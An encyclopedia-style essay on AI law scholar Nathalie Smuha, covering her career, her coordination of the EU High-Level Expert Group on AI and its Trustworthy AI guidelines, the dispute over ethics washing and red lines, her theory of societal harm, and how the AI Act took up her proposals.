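# Nathalie Smuha: career and work in AI law

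## Studies in law and philosophy, and practice as a lawyer in Brussels

Nathalie A. Smuha is a legal scholar and philosopher who works on the law and ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). She trained in Belgium and the United States, practised law in Brussels, and in 2017 began an academic career at KU Leuven, a Dutch-speaking university in Belgium. During her doctoral research there, she also coordinated the European Commission's expert group on AI. On 1 August 2025 she became an assistant professor at the University of Toronto's Henry N.R. Jackman Faculty of Law (Jackman Law, 2025). Some older profiles, including Columbia Law School's *Nathalie Smuha*, still list her at KU Leuven. She studies how digital technologies affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, the principle that the law also binds those who govern.

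The University of Toronto's staff profile, *Nathalie A. Smuha*, gives the dates of most of her posts since 2022. The dates for her earlier years at Leuven come from *Nathalie Smuha*, an entry on researchportal.be, a public register of Flemish research. The date of her Birmingham visit comes from the Brussels School of Competition.

| Years | Post or degree |
|---|---|
| Before September 2017 | Law degrees at KU Leuven and the University of Chicago; associate in an international law firm in Brussels |
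| From September 2017 | Assistant lecturer, KU Leuven Faculty of Law |
| October 2018 to December 2022 | Doctoral fellow of the Research Foundation Flanders (FWO), KU Leuven |
| By 2019 | Coordinator of the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) |
| 2021 to 2025 | Visiting and teaching posts at Birmingham, Chicago, New York University, Columbia and Oxford |
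| 2022 | Doctoral thesis in law; master's thesis in philosophy; Mercier Award and Whizin Essay Prize |
| 2022 to 2025 | Postdoctoral fellow, KU Leuven, and from 2023 also part-time assistant professor |
| Since 1 August 2025 | Assistant professor, University of Toronto |

### Degrees

Smuha holds six degrees. Five are from KU Leuven: a bachelor's and a master's in law, a bachelor's and a master's in philosophy, and a doctorate in law. The sixth is an LL.M. from the University of Chicago, a one-year master's for people already trained as lawyers. The public profiles don't give years for the degrees, but the doctoral thesis and the philosophy thesis are both dated 2022.

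Smuha recalls in the *Acknowledgements* of her book *Algorithmic Rule By Law* (2025) that Bart Raymaekers, who later co-supervised her doctorate, noticed her passion for philosophy when she was a bachelor's student. She specialised in international and European law. At Chicago she studied law and ethics, according to *Nathalie Smuha*, a speaker profile by Knowledge4Innovation, a Brussels platform for innovation policy. She later did her master's in philosophy alongside her doctorate in law, and regards the two projects as complementary.

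### The philosophy thesis

Roger Vergauwen and Luc Anckaert supervised the philosophy thesis. Vergauwen had written on AI and the philosophy of mind, and Anckaert had written on Franz Rosenzweig and Emmanuel Levinas, two of the thinkers Smuha relies on most.

In *The Human Condition in an Algorithmized World*, Smuha (2022) criticizes how companies and governments were using ethics to deal with the risks of AI. Companies published principles, set up ethics boards and built tools to check software for bias, while consultancies sold ethical reviews. Smuha welcomed these initiatives and the binding rules that were beginning to follow, but thought them insufficient because they were all based on the assumption that AI would be everywhere and dealt only with how to make it acceptable. She uses a Flemish proverb to liken this to mopping the floor while the tap is running.

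She thinks the enthusiasm for AI rests on a belief that more data leads to better decisions, and she criticises that belief on several grounds. She argues that people who leave decisions to data confuse facts with values. A law firm can safely use software to check whether an applicant has the required degree, because people have already decided that the degree matters. If the firm also uses software to determine which qualities make someone right for the job, it hands over that decision too, and the choice is hidden in whatever the programmers set the system to optimise. The results are not neutral either. Amazon trained a recruitment tool on records of its mostly male staff, and the tool marked down women's CVs. Some qualities also cannot be measured directly, so a bank has to judge creditworthiness from proxies such as income and debts, and badly chosen proxies lead to bad judgments.

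Smuha bases her criticism of this outlook on something independent of technology, the fact that people exist in relation to one another. Rosenzweig held that meaning arises when people speak to each other, and that reason on its own tends to dissolve individuals into a system. For Levinas, ethics begins face to face, when another person's need makes one responsible for that person. Hannah Arendt valued plurality, meaning a shared public world where different people speak and act together. All three opposed totalising thought, which fits everyone into a single scheme, and Smuha sees the same tendency in the large-scale use of AI.

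In the core of the thesis, Smuha traces the consequences for how people think, treat others and experience time. Software sorts people into categories, and those who fit none of them tend to be left out. When IBM tried to make its facial recognition data more diverse, for example, it removed faces that its labellers could not label as male or female. Someone misclassified by a computer often has nobody to object or explain to, as they would if a person had misjudged them. Smuha concedes that people can apply rules just as mechanically, and gives the "not-so-hypothetical" case of a university that fails a master's paper solely because it is two pages too long.

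Her account of how people treat others draws on Arendt's study of Adolf Eichmann, who organised the mass deportation of Jews during the Second World War. Arendt ascribed his deeds to thoughtlessness, an inability to consider his actions from anyone else's point of view. Smuha also cites the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which participants gave what they believed were ever stronger electric shocks to another person because an authority told them to. Participants were more likely to obey the further away the victim was. Smuha argues that an official who acts on an AI system's output is in a comparable position. Such an official does not see the person affected, carries out one step in a long chain, and is inclined to trust the computer, so harm can follow without anyone intending it or feeling responsible for it.

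AI systems learn from the past, so they carry old inequalities forward. Smuha's example is predictive policing. Officers patrol where the software sends them and find crime because they are looking there, and the new data then seems to confirm the software's predictions. Such predictions help bring about the future they describe and leave people less room to do the unexpected, which Arendt considered the essence of freedom.

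Smuha ends with directions for research rather than a worked-out policy. She wants societies to decide where AI should not be used, to put the choices built into AI systems under democratic control, with a say for the people subject to those systems, and to allow for exceptional cases.

Much of this rests on an analogy with totalitarianism rather than a finding. Milgram tested obedience to an experimenter, not reliance on software, and Smuha deliberately leaves aside how AI might improve human relationships. Her premise that a person affected by an AI system has no chance to speak or reason with it is also dated, since people now argue with chatbots every day. Her point about responsibility still holds, because a chatbot that can discuss a decision still cannot be held responsible for it.

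The thesis won the 2022 Whizin Prize, an essay prize for new thinking on contemporary Jewish ethics. The Center for Jewish Ethics, part of the Reconstructionist Rabbinical College in the United States, runs the contest for rabbinical and graduate students. Reconstructing Judaism's *The Whizin Prize Essays* lists Smuha as the only winner that year. In *What It Means to Be Human in an Algorithmized World*, an interview about the prize published by Reconstructing Judaism, Smuha said that law "does not suffice" for understanding how AI affects people's lives, and that philosophy offers a broader view.

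The University of Toronto also lists a Mercier Award from KU Leuven's Institute of Philosophy in 2022. The public profiles do not name the work that earned it. It may be different from the Mercier Prize for metaphysics, which the institute awards jointly with its counterpart in Louvain-la-Neuve. UCLouvain (2021) lists no laureate for that prize in 2022.

### Legal practice in Brussels

Smuha practised law before doing any of this research. She qualified at the New York Bar after the Chicago LL.M., a common route for lawyers from outside the United States, and was also a member of the Brussels Bar. She worked in Brussels as an associate, a lawyer employed by a firm who is not a partner. The public profiles omit the firm's name and the dates. Knowledge4Innovation and Internet Policy Review's *Nathalie A. Smuha* mention only an international law firm, and Columbia Law School mentions only private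 practice.

She advised companies on EU competition law, EU procedural law and EU regulation more generally. Competition law forbids companies from forming cartels, for instance by agreeing on prices, and dominant companies from abusing their position. It also requires companies to report large mergers in advance, so that the authorities can approve them, block them or attach conditions. Brussels is a centre for this work because the European Commission, the EU's executive body, investigates and decides such cases.

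Legal 500's *Evi Mattioli*, a profile of a senior associate at another firm with a Brussels office, gives an idea of the daily tasks. Mattioli files mergers with the Commission and national authorities, negotiates remedies (the concessions that win approval for a deal), and assists clients under investigation for cartels or abuse of dominance. Procedural law determines which documents the company may see in such a case, when it may reply to the charges, and how it can challenge the outcome before the EU courts in Luxembourg.

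Technology companies gave Brussels competition lawyers much of this work. Webb and Madge-Wyld (2016) surveyed the city's leading practices for *Global Competition Review* and described teams defending Google in two Commission investigations, one into online search and one into its Android mobile system. The Commission had already issued a statement of objections, which sets out its charges, in the search case. No public source connects Smuha with these investigations. However, questions about AI came up in cases she handled as a lawyer, and the scope of the problem proved hard to grasp, according to Reconstructing Judaism.

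### How the EU makes law, and how law differs from guidelines

The Commission applies existing rules in competition cases but has a different role when the EU makes new ones. Most of Smuha's later work concerns that rule-making process.

A regulation is an EU law that applies directly in every member state, without national parliaments having to pass their own laws. The Commission drafts and proposes the text, which then goes to the European Parliament, elected by EU citizens, and the Council, made up of ministers from the national governments. Both can amend the text, and they negotiate a single version, which becomes law only if both adopt it. This can take years. The Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence, in April 2021, and Parliament and the Council adopted it in 2024.

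Guidelines can appear much faster than regulations because they need no vote in Parliament or Council, but they are not legally binding. Public authorities can enforce a regulation against a company that disregards it, whereas a company breaks no law by disregarding the ethics guidelines that the AI HLEG published in April 2019.

In the thesis, Smuha compares two definitions of AI. The expert group's definition, which accompanied the guidelines, described at length how such systems perceive their surroundings, reason about data and choose actions. For the proposed AI Act, the Commission replaced it with a shorter definition tied to a list of programming techniques in an annex, presumably because the older one was too long and open to give legal certainty. A vague definition is acceptable in guidelines, but a company needs to know whether a regulation applies to its product.

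Smuha disagrees with critics who concluded that ethics was the wrong tool and wanted law to replace it. They accused companies of "ethics-washing", the use of voluntary principles to avoid stricter rules. Smuha accepts that some companies do this, but she sees ethics as a rigorous way of examining and justifying conduct, and thinks those who treat it as a softer version of law misunderstand both. She adds that binding rules, however strictly authorities enforce them, can leave the deeper questions about AI's place in society unaddressed, as guidelines do.

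### Return to Leuven in 2017

Smuha left legal practice for KU Leuven in 2017. She joined the Institute for European Law as an assistant lecturer on 1 September, welcomed by Geert Van Calster, who became her doctoral supervisor. Her work concentrated on how the EU regulates new technologies, especially AI. On 1 October 2018, she began an FWO fellowship for a project on privacy and EU regulation titled "Safeguarding privacy in a world of algorithmic angels and artificial monsters". As part of that research, she worked at DG CONNECT, the Commission department for digital policy, where she coordinated the AI HLEG.

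## Coordinating the European Commission's expert group on AI

### The group and the coordinator's post

The Commission published a strategy for AI in April 2018. It wanted to boost investment, prepare for economic change and ensure an adequate ethical and legal framework, and it sought outside advice on the framework. On 14 June it announced in *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018) that it had appointed 52 experts from universities, companies and civil society to the AI HLEG.

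The group had to write ethics guidelines for people who develop, deploy or use AI, and then policy and investment recommendations for the EU institutions and national governments. Pekka Ala-Pietilä chaired the group. According to slides presented at the European Parliament in March 2019, Nozha Boujemaa led the working group on the guidelines and Barry O'Sullivan led the one on the recommendations.

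Smuha worked at DG CONNECT, the Commission department in charge of the group, and was not one of its 52 members. The AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) lists her at the front as the group's coordinator and contact person. According to a notice on the same page, Commission staff "facilitated" the drafting, but the group was solely responsible for the contents.

In *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Computer Law Review International*, Smuha (2019) describes the process she coordinated. The members met nine times in nine months and exchanged views online between meetings. They also had to deal with comments from the public and national governments. The Guidelines are the members' work rather than Smuha's, because only members could adopt the text, or refuse to sign it and write a dissenting opinion.

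Smuha held the post for at most a little over a year. In the preface to *Algorithmic Rule By Law*, Smuha (2024) recalls coordinating the group when it had just begun its work, and the December 2018 draft lists her. In the August 2019 article she writes that she "was" the coordinator, though the group continued until July 2020.

### From the draft to the Guidelines

The group published its draft on 18 December 2018. The draft gave trustworthy AI two components, technical robustness and an "ethical purpose" that covered fundamental rights, regulation and ethical principles. It then set out five principles and ten requirements.

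The AI HLEG also listed "critical concerns": identifying people without their consent, AI systems that pass for human, the scoring of citizens by public authorities, and lethal autonomous weapons. The members could not agree how serious these were, and said so in the draft. They disagreed most about the long term. Some wanted to warn of artificial consciousness, machines that make moral judgments and act on them, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) that improves itself without supervision. AGI means AI that can learn any intellectual task a human can. The draft called these scenarios speculative and perhaps very unlikely, but potentially very harmful.

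The public could comment until 1 February 2019, and the Commission received more than 500 comments, according to its page on the *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018). Smuha reports that commenters were as divided over AGI as the group's members, and that some found the tone too negative and others too optimistic. They largely agreed on other points, and the group revised the draft to put more emphasis on the context in which a system operates and to add a section on what to do when principles conflict. It also dropped the aim of trustworthy AI "made in Europe", because commenters wanted the same standards for all AI used in Europe, wherever it came from.

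Many commenters also complained that the draft mixed up ethics and law. It put regulation and ethical principles into a single component, which could seem to suggest that a company might choose one instead of the other. A small legal task force revised the text to remove that impression. It split the component in two, so that AI had to be both lawful and ethical, and the group restated that the Guidelines did not replace present or future regulation.

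The group finished in March, and the Guidelines came out on 8 April 2019. The Commission has about 700 expert groups and is free to ignore their advice, but on the same day it issued a Communication that supported the Guidelines' main requirements and encouraged everyone working with AI to apply them. A Communication is a formal policy statement that needs the agreement of all the Commission's departments, so it gave the Guidelines political weight, though they remained voluntary.

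### What trustworthy AI means

Under the final Guidelines, trustworthy AI must be lawful, ethical and robust. Lawful AI complies with all applicable laws and regulations, and ethical AI adheres to ethical principles and values. AI must be robust both technically and in its social setting, because a system built with good intentions can still cause harm. All three components are necessary, and they apply to the people and organisations behind a system as well as to the software.

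The group then set out four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which roughly means that people can find out how a system works and why it produced a given result. It based them on fundamental rights, drawing on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and international human rights law. The group dropped the draft's fifth principle, beneficence (doing good), which had been among the most controversial points.

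From the principles the group derived seven requirements, which the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) and Smuha both set out:

| Requirement | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Fundamental rights, informed decisions by users, human control over the system |
| Technical robustness and safety | Resistance to attack, a fallback plan, accuracy, reliable and reproducible results |
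| Privacy and data governance | Respect for privacy, quality and integrity of data, control over access to it |
| Transparency | Traceable decisions, explanations, telling people that they are dealing with AI |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Avoiding unfair bias, accessibility, involving the people affected |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Sustainability, effects on society and democracy |
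| Accountability | Audits, reporting of negative effects, handling of trade-offs, redress |

The last part is an assessment list, which turns each requirement into questions that an organisation can put to itself about a particular system.

Suppose a public authority wants to use software to screen claims for a welfare benefit. Under the requirement of human agency and oversight, it would first examine whether the software could interfere with claimants' fundamental rights, then decide how officials control it. An official might be able to intervene in every decision ("human-in-the-loop") or monitor the system and step in when something goes wrong ("human-on-the-loop"). The authority should also keep the power to decide when to use the software ("human-in-command"). These measures help little if officials approve the software's recommendations without scrutiny, a danger Smuha later discussed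 in her philosophy thesis.

Transparency would require the authority to record the data and steps behind each decision and to tell claimants that software is involved. When the authority rejects a claim, it should give the claimant an understandable explanation, for instance that the income on file was above the limit. This is easy with simple rules and much harder with a model that learned patterns from past cases. In *No red lines*, published in English by the research and advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, Klöver and Fanta point out that the Guidelines call for explanations of decisions that seriously affect people's lives but leave open how to provide them, a problem researchers are still working on.

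For accountability, auditors would need to be able to examine the software, and claimants would need a way to get mistakes corrected. The AI HLEG's draft used a similar case, in which a system misreads a claim for medicine and wrongly refuses to reimburse it. Money may be enough to make up for that, but if the system discriminated against the claimant, an explanation and an apology might matter at least as much.

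Since the Guidelines are not binding, a rejected claimant would have to rely on existing law, such as data protection or administrative law. Access Now, a digital rights organisation whose policy manager Fanny Hidvegi sat on the group, made a related criticism in its statement *Laying down the law on AI*. It said the Guidelines name lawfulness as a component of trustworthy AI but don't explain which laws apply or where they fall short.

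### The pilot and the policy recommendations

The group was uneasy about releasing the assessment list. It had planned to test the list on a few real uses of AI first, but ran out of time and proposed a public pilot instead. From 26 June to 1 December 2019, organisations tested the list and commented through a survey, interviews and an online forum. Smuha thought this a promising way to make policy, since the EU could learn how to govern a new technology before writing rules for it, but she added that it remained to be seen whether the Commission would make proper use of the results. The group presented the final list in July 2020, after Smuha had left the post.

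The group published its policy recommendations on the day the pilot began. The European Commission's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* lists 33 of them. Many dealt with competitiveness and investment, but the group also moved closer to binding rules. It wanted a ban on the mass scoring of individuals and restraint in mass surveillance, according to *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, a summary by ALLAI, an organisation that three members founded. It also asked the EU to consider requiring traceability, audits and checks before use for AI that significantly affects people's lives. In the example above, this could make good practice a legal duty for the authority.

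Access Now's *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions* welcomed the proposed ban but complained that the overriding aim was to get AI adopted as widely and quickly as possible. Industry was more satisfied. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology lobby DIGITALEUROPE and co-rapporteur for the chapter on regulation, called the pilot "a true landmark for digital policies" (DIGITALEUROPE, 2019).

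The idea of trustworthy AI also spread beyond the EU. In May 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published principles built on it, and 42 countries adopted them. Smuha took this as confirmation that the group's framework was sound, but the evidence is weak because, as she also notes, the Commission and several AI HLEG members had sat on the OECD's expert group.

### The dispute over ethics washing

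Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and one of the 52 members, was among the harshest critics of the Guidelines. In his slides for the European Parliament, he also counted ethical debates held to delay regulation as ethics washing. He then made the charge publicly in *Ethics washing made in Europe*, an op-ed for the German newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*. According to extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he considered the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", since only people can be trustworthy, and saw it as decoration for an investment strategy.

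In the same op-ed, Metzinger called the Guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but still the best text in the world on the subject. In a 2021 interview with the German magazine Forschung & Lehre, he still thought the basic European idea was exactly right.

His main complaint was about "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. He told Klöver and Fanta that he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of defining them. They held workshops and came up with several, including research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring and the automated identification of people by facial recognition. Industry representatives then pressed to have the term removed from the whole document. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, another member, said that Bonefeld-Dahl had ensured this. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

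This account comes from members who lost the argument, and industry was not uniformly against red lines, since Bergmann himself worked for a company. But the final text supports their main point, since it refers to concerns and tensions instead of non-negotiable limits. DataEthics, another organisation represented in the group, also describes the concerns as very general in *A human centric approach to AI*, and says that the group would continue to work on them. The group did so to some extent in June by recommending a ban on mass scoring, which was effectively a red line.

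The composition of the group made the dispute worse. Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members from companies, or 26 from industry including lobbying associations, which is exactly half the group. Access Now wrote of a business majority, a slight overstatement. By the same count, only four members were experts in ethics, and ten represented consumer and civil rights organisations. Pachl pointed out that the group had no academic specialist in data protection.

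The group split differently over long-term risks. Klöver and Fanta report that Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, both academics working on ethics, threatened to leave if the section on AGI and artificial consciousness stayed in. The group cut it down to a footnote recording that some members saw such risks and many others thought them unrealistic. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Haggstrom (2019) writes that he had helped Metzinger with text left out of the final version and shared his disappointment.

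### Smuha's defence of the Guidelines

Smuha wrote her article in her own name, but she had just coordinated the group and was hardly a neutral observer. She regards law and ethics as "both necessary, neither sufficient". Ethics can guide conduct where no law applies or the law is out of date. In her view, those who criticized the Guidelines for not being binding were blaming the wrong people, because the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines and expert groups have no power to make law. This is a defence of the group's members, but not of the Commission.

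Smuha has a good answer to the charge that the Guidelines were meant to replace law. Many EU laws already applied to AI, the Commission was reviewing several of them, and the same experts later recommended that it consider new binding rules. Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming Commission president, had promised to propose legislation within 100 days of taking office. The Commission took longer, proposing the AI Act in April 2021, and says the seven requirements guided its legislative work.

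Metzinger's definition also covers delay, which is harder to rule out. Klöver and Fanta report that the group had suspended its own discussion of legislation in November 2018 for fear of not finishing the Guidelines in time. Smuha replies to critics that nobody had declared a moratorium on new regulation, but regulation can be delayed without one. In her later preface, she recalls that hardly anyone at the Commission thought a new regulation was needed when the group started. If so, there was no planned AI law to delay, but critics also had good reason to doubt that one would follow.

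Smuha points to a paragraph the group added after the consultation, which clarifies that "trustworthy" also covers the people and organisations that build and use a system. This answers Metzinger's objection that machines cannot be trustworthy, but not his suspicion that the term was mainly useful for marketing.

She also concedes that nine months was very short for 52 people to write two reports, and that members criticised the timetable. A comparable Commission group on digital technology and labour markets also had nine months, but only nine experts.

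Her defence of the group's composition is less convincing. She argues that companies had to take part because they would apply the Guidelines, and that adopting texts by consensus prevented any one camp from imposing its views. No member wrote a dissenting opinion, and on AGI and beneficence the disagreements often cut across the camps. Klöver and Fanta's account of Dignum and Floridi supports her on AGI. But a consensus rule also makes it easy for a camp to keep a sentence out of a text, which is what Metzinger and Pachl accused industry of doing. The group's rules allowed members to vote if consensus failed, but industry held half the seats and could have denied any proposal a majority by voting together.

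In a critical reply in the same journal, Molavi (2019) returned to the question of diversity and called for effective red lines and a focus on law enforcement. Smuha's article does not discuss the removal of the red lines. The closest equivalent she cites is a passage in the section on trade-offs, under which the development or use of a system "should not proceed in that form" if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. Metzinger also acknowledged that passage in his slides. It sets a real limit, but the organisation that wants to use the system judges whether the limit applies, whereas a red line would have settled the matter in advance.

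## Doctoral research at KU Leuven: societal harm and legally trustworthy AI

### The doctoral project and advisory work

Smuha coordinated the AI HLEG alongside her FWO fellowship until July 2019, as Smuha and Yeung (2025) note in *The European Union's AI Act*. Karen Yeung joined Geert Van Calster and Bart Raymaekers as a supervisor of Smuha's doctorate. Yeung, a professor of law, ethics and informatics at the University of Birmingham, had been a member of the AI HLEG. In 2021 Smuha was a visiting researcher at Birmingham's Legal, Ethical & Accountable Digital Society (LEADS) Lab, which Yeung headed.

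The subject of Smuha's doctoral research changed along the way. The Flemish research register still lists the project under a title about privacy, but the abstract describes a thesis about public authorities' use of algorithms and the erosion of the rule of law, and never mentions privacy. Smuha gives no reason for the change there, though her work from 2021 suggests one. Data protection law mostly gives people rights over their own data, and she had come to think that some serious harms of AI leave nobody in a position to use those rights.

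The fellowship left room for Smuha to advise several organisations on policy alongside her research. Her role at the OECD is the best documented, because the OECD's own profile lists her as a member of its network of AI experts and of its expert group on AI, data and privacy. Internet Policy Review and the University of Toronto both mention that she was also an independent expert on the AI committee of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. According to the OECD profile, she launched "several policy initiatives" in the ethics and law working group of AI4Belgium, a Belgian AI coalition, but the profile doesn't name them. The University of Toronto says only that she "assisted" UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, with AI policy. None of these profiles identifies a passage in a treaty, recommendation or national plan that Smuha wrote or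 changed, so her influence on the results is unproven.

### Three kinds of harm

In *Beyond the individual*, Smuha (2021) defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest, following the philosopher Joel Feinberg. She distinguishes three types of harm by whose interest is set back. Individual harm affects an identifiable person. Collective harm is the sum of the harms that members of a group suffer, even if they are strangers to each other. Societal harm affects an interest that society as a whole holds, beyond the interests of its members.

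One of her examples is a facial recognition system that is biased against people of colour. If the police use it and wrongly stop a man because of a false match, he suffers individual harm. If the system treats other people of colour in the same way, these cases together make up a collective harm. A white resident who never passes the cameras also has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, and the damage the police do to that interest is the societal harm.

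The man can sue for discrimination. The resident usually can't, because courts generally expect claimants to show that someone infringed their own rights or harmed them directly. Protection for everyone therefore depends on the man going to court, and Smuha gives three reasons why people in his position often don't:

- **The knowledge gap problem.** He may not know that the police used software, or may be unable to prove that it caused the stop.
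- **The threshold problem.** The stop may have cost him ten minutes, while a lawsuit would cost him months and a lot of money.
- **The egocentrism problem.** People sometimes agree to a harmful practice because they get something out of it. This fits another of her examples better, in which users give an app their data in return for a free service and a political campaign then uses the data to manipulate voters. The users consented, but the voters did not, and neither did anyone else with an interest in a fair election.

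Societal harm is also hard to attribute to anyone. It tends to appear years later and to result from widespread use, so each organisation can say that its own contribution was harmless. Many companies may have supplied parts of a system, and many officials may have been involved in using it.

Smuha still sees value in human rights law, citing the *Urgenda* case of 2019, in which claimants used human rights to make the Dutch state cut greenhouse gas emissions faster. But she doesn't think such cases can fill the gap, because courts usually still require proof of individual harm.

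Publications outside law journals have used the classification, including LSE's *Visualising societal harms of AI* (2023) and the blog post *AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual* (2022).

### Remedies from environmental law

Like the societal harm AI can cause, pollution builds up slowly from many sources, and it harms people who live far away or are not yet born. The EU responded with environmental rules that do not depend on a victim going to court, and Smuha proposes adapting three of them to AI.

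Environmental law requires an impact assessment, with public participation, before a project likely to affect the environment significantly can go ahead. Under Smuha's proposal, a public authority that wanted to use AI in its decisions would likewise have to assess the effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law before it designed or bought the system. It would publish the assessment and invite comments. If the project went ahead, the system would have to meet standards on matters such as documentation, bias and accuracy, and independent auditors could examine it once it was in use.

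The EU also has an environment agency that collects and publishes independent information. Smuha wants a new or existing body to do the same for AI's effects on society, partly to close the knowledge gap.

The last model is the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives members of the public the right to get environmental information, have a say in decisions, and go to court if an authority ignores these rights or breaks environmental law. They don't have to show that they were harmed. Smuha suggests giving people equivalent rights concerning AI in the public sector, and possibly concerning private services such as social media platforms that have become part of public life.

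She concedes that she has not examined where these rules fall short in environmental law, and that the EU might lack the legal power to copy them. The EU's first environmental laws give some reason to think it has that power. They rested on its general power to regulate the single market, because the treaties did not yet mention the environment. The AI Act rests mainly on the same power.

### Is a societal interest too vague to enforce?

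A judge can decide whether the police wrongly stopped a particular man, but it is much harder to decide whether they eroded equality. A company could also fairly complain that it does not know how to obey a duty not to harm society.

Smuha partly anticipates this. She admits that the damage is harder to measure than an oil spill, but argues that even the rule of law consists of elements that people can check one by one. She points to the World Justice Project's Rule of Law Index and the Commission's rule of law report. This is not a strong answer, because both assess whole countries. A country's score can fall for many reasons, so neither could isolate the contribution of one piece of software.

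Her remedies withstand criticism better than her answer does, because most are procedural. A court can establish that an authority never published an assessment, or ignored the comments on it, without measuring the health of democracy. The vagueness returns when someone has to decide which systems need an assessment. Lawmakers can settle that with a list, as they did for high-risk systems in the AI Act, though any list will miss some harmful systems and include some harmless ones.

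The objection is strongest against technical standards meant to measure societal harm. Smuha and Yeung themselves doubt that engineers can turn even fundamental rights into measurable standards, and democracy is surely no easier to measure.

The legal gap would remain even if societal harm were not a separate kind of harm. One could also object that everyone's interest in living in an equal society is just an individual interest that a great many people share, but those people still could not go to court over it.

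### Legally trustworthy AI

In a February 2020 White Paper, the Commission had divided AI into high-risk systems and everything else. Its later proposal for the AI Act had four tiers. It banned a few practices, set requirements for high-risk systems, required transparency about others, such as chatbots, and left the rest to voluntary codes. In most cases the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, would check for itself that the system complied, declare this and attach the CE mark, which the EU also uses for toys and medical devices.

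In August 2021 the LEADS Lab responded to the Commission's public consultation with *How the EU Can Achieve Legally Trustworthy AI*. Smuha, Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues (2021), a team of seven that included Yeung, noted that the AI HLEG's Guidelines had left the idea of lawful AI undeveloped. They argued that lawfulness requires more than obeying existing laws, because a system could comply with all of them and still harm people if the laws were inadequate. Their standard of legally trustworthy AI therefore applies to the law as well as the software. The law must protect fundamental rights, the rule of law and democracy, and must not allow systems that undermine them.

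The authors welcomed binding rules, the bans and a public database of high-risk systems, but thought the proposal failed on all three counts.

On fundamental rights, Smuha and her co-authors objected that providers would judge for themselves whether the remaining risks were "acceptable". Under human rights law, an interference with a right has to be necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. They gave the hypothetical example of software that identifies teenagers who need therapy to keep them from offending. If its scores also affect the teenagers' access to benefits or education, someone has to weigh the rights of the child, privacy and the presumption of innocence. A software company is unlikely to have the expertise to do this, and it has a commercial interest in the outcome.

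The rule of law requires effective enforcement, and the authors had little faith that the CE mark would provide it. The French company PIP had sold over 400,000 breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone, in violation of the mark's requirements. People affected by AI would have had no right to complain or seek redress under the Act, although EU data protection law grants both rights. National authorities might lack money and staff, as many already did when enforcing data protection law.

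As for democracy, the public would have had no say in changes to the list of high-risk uses. Private standards bodies would write the technical details, and consumer and civil society groups often lack the resources to take part.

Some of the authors' requests were probably beyond what the EU could adopt in this law. They acknowledged this and asked the Commission to use another law where necessary.

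### What the final Act took up

The Council adopted its position in December 2022, seeking a narrower definition of AI, more exceptions and a way for providers to decide that a system on the high-risk list was not really high-risk. Parliament followed in June 2023 with more bans, remedies for people affected by AI and compulsory assessments of the impact on fundamental rights. In the preface to her 2024 book, Smuha writes that Parliament's amendments included many provisions "that I, together with others, had fiercely advocated for". Digital rights groups were asking for much the same, so this does not show that the paper persuaded anyone. The EU adopted the final Act in spring 2024.

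The table compares the main requests with the final text, largely as Smuha and Yeung describe it.

| Request in 2021 | Adopted Act |
|---|---|
| A complaints procedure | Anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement can complain to the authorities |
| Information for people subject to high-risk systems | A right to an explanation of decisions that significantly affect them, with exceptions |
| Proper scrutiny of interference with fundamental rights | Public bodies and private providers of public services must assess the impact before using a high-risk system |
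| A ban on emotion recognition by police and other authorities with coercive powers | A ban at work and in education only; high-risk elsewhere |
| A ban on live facial recognition that goes beyond the police | A ban for the police only, with exceptions such as searches for victims or for suspects in serious crimes |
| Independent checks of more high-risk systems before use | Compulsory only for certain biometric systems |
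| Power for the Commission to add new fields to the high-risk list | The Commission can add uses within the eight existing fields, but no new fields |
| Public participation in revising the list | An advisory forum of stakeholders, but no right for the public to take part |

The final Act gave people some rights, but most companies still check their own systems. It is weaker than the proposal in one respect, because it kept the Council's idea of letting providers decide that a listed system poses no significant risk. Providers must justify the decision and register the system, and the Commission can overrule them.

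The argument about societal harm had the least effect. The Act defines risk in terms of health, safety and fundamental rights, and its ban on manipulative AI covers significant harm to a person or a group, which leaves out harm to society as such. The complaints procedure comes closest to what Smuha wanted, because people can complain without being victims. But their complaints go to a supervisory authority, whereas the Aarhus model would let them go to court.

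In their 2025 chapter, Smuha and Yeung find it hard to conclude that the Act offers much more than "motherhood and apple pie", meaning principles nobody would oppose. Smuha mainly wrote the parts on the Act's history and contents. There they object that providers still judge whether risks borne by other people are acceptable, and warn that the impact assessments may become a box-ticking exercise because the Act promises an automated tool to simplify them.

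Yeung wrote most of the part on enforcement, which focuses on technical standards. A company that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the Act, so those who write the standards will largely determine how much protection the Act gives. Most of them are engineers, often from large companies, with little knowledge of human rights law. Gaps will be hard to fix, because member states generally cannot add stricter rules of their own.

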